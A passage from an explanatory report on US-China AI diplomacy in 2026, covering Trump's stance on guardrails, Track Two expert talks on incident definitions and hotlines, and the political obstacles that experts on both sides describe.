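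Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times. His position was compatible with a communication channel, which restricts neither side, but made it harder to win support for common testing standards or limits on cyber operations.

Scott Kennedy argues that useful Track Two work needs official support and political leadership, and in 2026 the two governments only partly met those conditions. The presidents provided some leadership by twice agreeing to talk about AI, but lower-level officials still had to decide what counts as an incident and who answers a call at night. Experts had drafted answers to both questions by mid-September. Neither government has said whether it will adopt them.

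Xiao came to a similar conclusion from the Chinese side, writing in September that experts were already discussing many of the technical problems in Track Two meetings and that the main obstacles were political. Xiao added that researchers from the two countries were finding it harder to meet. Before the May summit, Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* had quoted someone with a similar complaint, that senior Western figures had become reluctant to deal directly with China on AI, who hoped a positive signal from the two presidents would change that. By Xiao's account, it had not done so by September.
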